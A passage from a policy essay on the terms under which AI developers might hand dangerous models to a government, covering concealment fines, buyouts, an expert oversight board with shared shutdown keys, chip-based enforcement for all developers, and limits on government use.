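A fine could discourage a company from hiding a dangerous model. If a company caught doing so still receives the $80 billion, minus the fine, and the chance of discovery is even, concealment is worth 0.5 × $100 billion + 0.5 × ($80 billion − the fine). The fine must then exceed $20 billion to make honesty more profitable. If the chance of discovery is only one in five, the fine must exceed $80 billion, which is everything the company would receive. Inspectors who are likely to find a hidden model would therefore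 do more good than a larger fine.

This term could be too expensive to meet. At 2026 valuations, buying Anthropic or OpenAI outright would cost more than $1 trillion, and Congress might refuse to spend it, especially if voters agreed with Ackerman that the owners deserve nothing. Buying a single model would be much cheaper, but the company could then train another. The government could reduce that risk by paying in instalments and ending the payments if the company built a replacement without permission.

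### A named recipient with its own overseers

A company that distrusts the government in general might trust a particular body with known powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts that could approve or forbid new training runs. Congress would give the board this authority, so the project's managers could not ignore its decisions. Separate auditors would check how the project handled risk, and staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret.

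Belfield would go further and have the United States and its allies develop the most advanced models in partnership with companies. Forethought suggests giving the members of such a coalition fixed votes, weighted so that small countries would not have far more power per person than large ones. The arrangement would expire after some years and members would have to negotiate a new one, so that rules written in an emergency would not become permanent.

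Bostrom's cryptographic keys could also help here, though he proposes them to protect investors, not to restrain a public owner. Suppose the expert board, a court and three allied governments each held a key, and the system ran only while at least three of them approved. A president could not run it without outside support. But any three of the five could shut it down during an attack by withdrawing approval, which a US government might find unacceptable.

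No design can fully protect an oversight board from the government that created it. A president could fill it with loyal members or keep it uninformed, and Congress could repeal the law. Engineers working for the government could remove the switches. These safeguards would at least make an abuse of power slower and more visible, giving courts, allies and staff some time to respond.

### The same duty for every developer

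If all developers had a duty to hand over such systems, none would have to fear giving up its own while a rival kept one. Belfield's work suggests that governments could enforce this duty by letting only developers that accept it accumulate specialised chips. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of these chips, and many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. The rule would need to cover only the 5 to 10 largest companies, so small firms would escape most of the burden.

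Foreign developers are the main threat to this term. A Chinese company with its own chips could ignore it, and a model that anyone can download has no single owner who could hand it over. Methods that need fewer chips would also weaken the government's control over developers at home. Forethought recommends that a coalition offer countries outside it a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty. Without these, those countries would have more reason to steal the model or bomb the data centres.

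Companies subject to the duty could weaken it by lobbying for exemptions. The agreement would be more robust if it took effect only once all the leading American developers have signed or Congress has made it law. A developer could then commit early without the risk of being the only one bound.

### Limits on what the recipient may do

After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic would be very unlikely to give the government a stronger model without limits. An agreement could ban mass surveillance of Americans, fully autonomous weapons and any use against political opponents. It could also list the government's purposes for taking the system, such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them. The government would have to keep records of every use for its overseers to inspect.

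Vague wording could defeat these limits. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", and a government can change the law or interpret it in secret. The limits would also have to cover later models, because an agency could honor them for one system and then train the next without them.

The agreement would need a penalty for breaking the limits. Having the overseers shut the system down until the government complied would be safer than returning it to the company, which had already agreed that it should not keep such a dangerous model. The government would lose the use of the system if it abused it, and the company would have no financial reason to accuse the government falsely.
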